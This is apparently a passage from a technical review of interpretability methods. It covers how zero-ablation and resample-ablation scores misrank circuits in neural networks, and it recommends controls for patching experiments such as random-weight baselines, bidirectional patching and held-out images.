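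When the rest of the model was replaced with activations from other inputs, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Zero-ablation, which sets those activations to zero instead, could be much less reliable. On one task where the model must choose a later year, it raised the error rate from 4.4% to 53.4%. In one model with a known mechanism, the zero-ablation score ranked an altered version above that mechanism in 72% of comparisons. The higher-ranked circuits gave the model's answer 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits ranked below them.

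Circuits found by four automated methods also had this problem, with error rates of 13.2% to 24.4% when the replacement activations came from other inputs. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors partly to the changed inputs that a circuit receives once the rest of the network is removed. Restoring selected activations from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 errors chosen for the test, which supports this explanation.

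The score and the test on new inputs were bound to disagree somewhat, because the score compares whole probability distributions while the test compares only answers. The test also replaces activations outside the circuit, so it doesn't directly measure the normal mechanism. These points matter less for the 61-point gap, which is too large to come just from inputs where the top answers were almost equally likely.

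The same distortion can occur in convolutional networks. If a channel normally receives +5 from the circuit and −3 from the rest of the network, setting the rest to zero changes its input from 2 to 5. A circuit may score well because it is robust to such changes. Hamblin et al., Andrade et al. and Anani et al. all set the discarded parts to zero, so their scores should be checked again using activations from other images.

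### Controls for patching experiments

No single check catches all these failures, and some catch only one.

- Random networks reveal when the search itself has produced the result. The experimenter gives a block random weights and repeats the search for a direction. If the new direction works as well as the old one, the patch is no evidence that training created a component there. Masks on random networks gave a similar warning.
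- Comparing a single-direction patch with a patch of the whole channels can expose the subspace illusion. If the direction has a large effect and the channels that contain it have none, something is wrong. In a network without skip connections, patching a whole layer always recovers the full effect, so the experimenter should instead remove the part of the direction that the next layer ignores and patch again.
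- Patching in both directions catches redundancy that hides an effect, and components that work only when another cue is present. It doesn't catch the illusion, since v recovered the full gap both ways.
- Held-out images catch directions that fit only the images used to find them. When Makelov and colleagues searched with only two names, the direction worked much better on those names than on new data. Testing each circuit on the images used to find the other also catches circuits that look different but do the same job. The illusion can survive this control too.
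- Networks with a known mechanism test the whole method, including its score. Havasi and colleagues' multi-input networks are good candidates because nearly every activation they measured depends on only one of the images. A method that finds no separation there is missing real components. The versions trained more often on identical images share more features, so the method should also report less separation in those.
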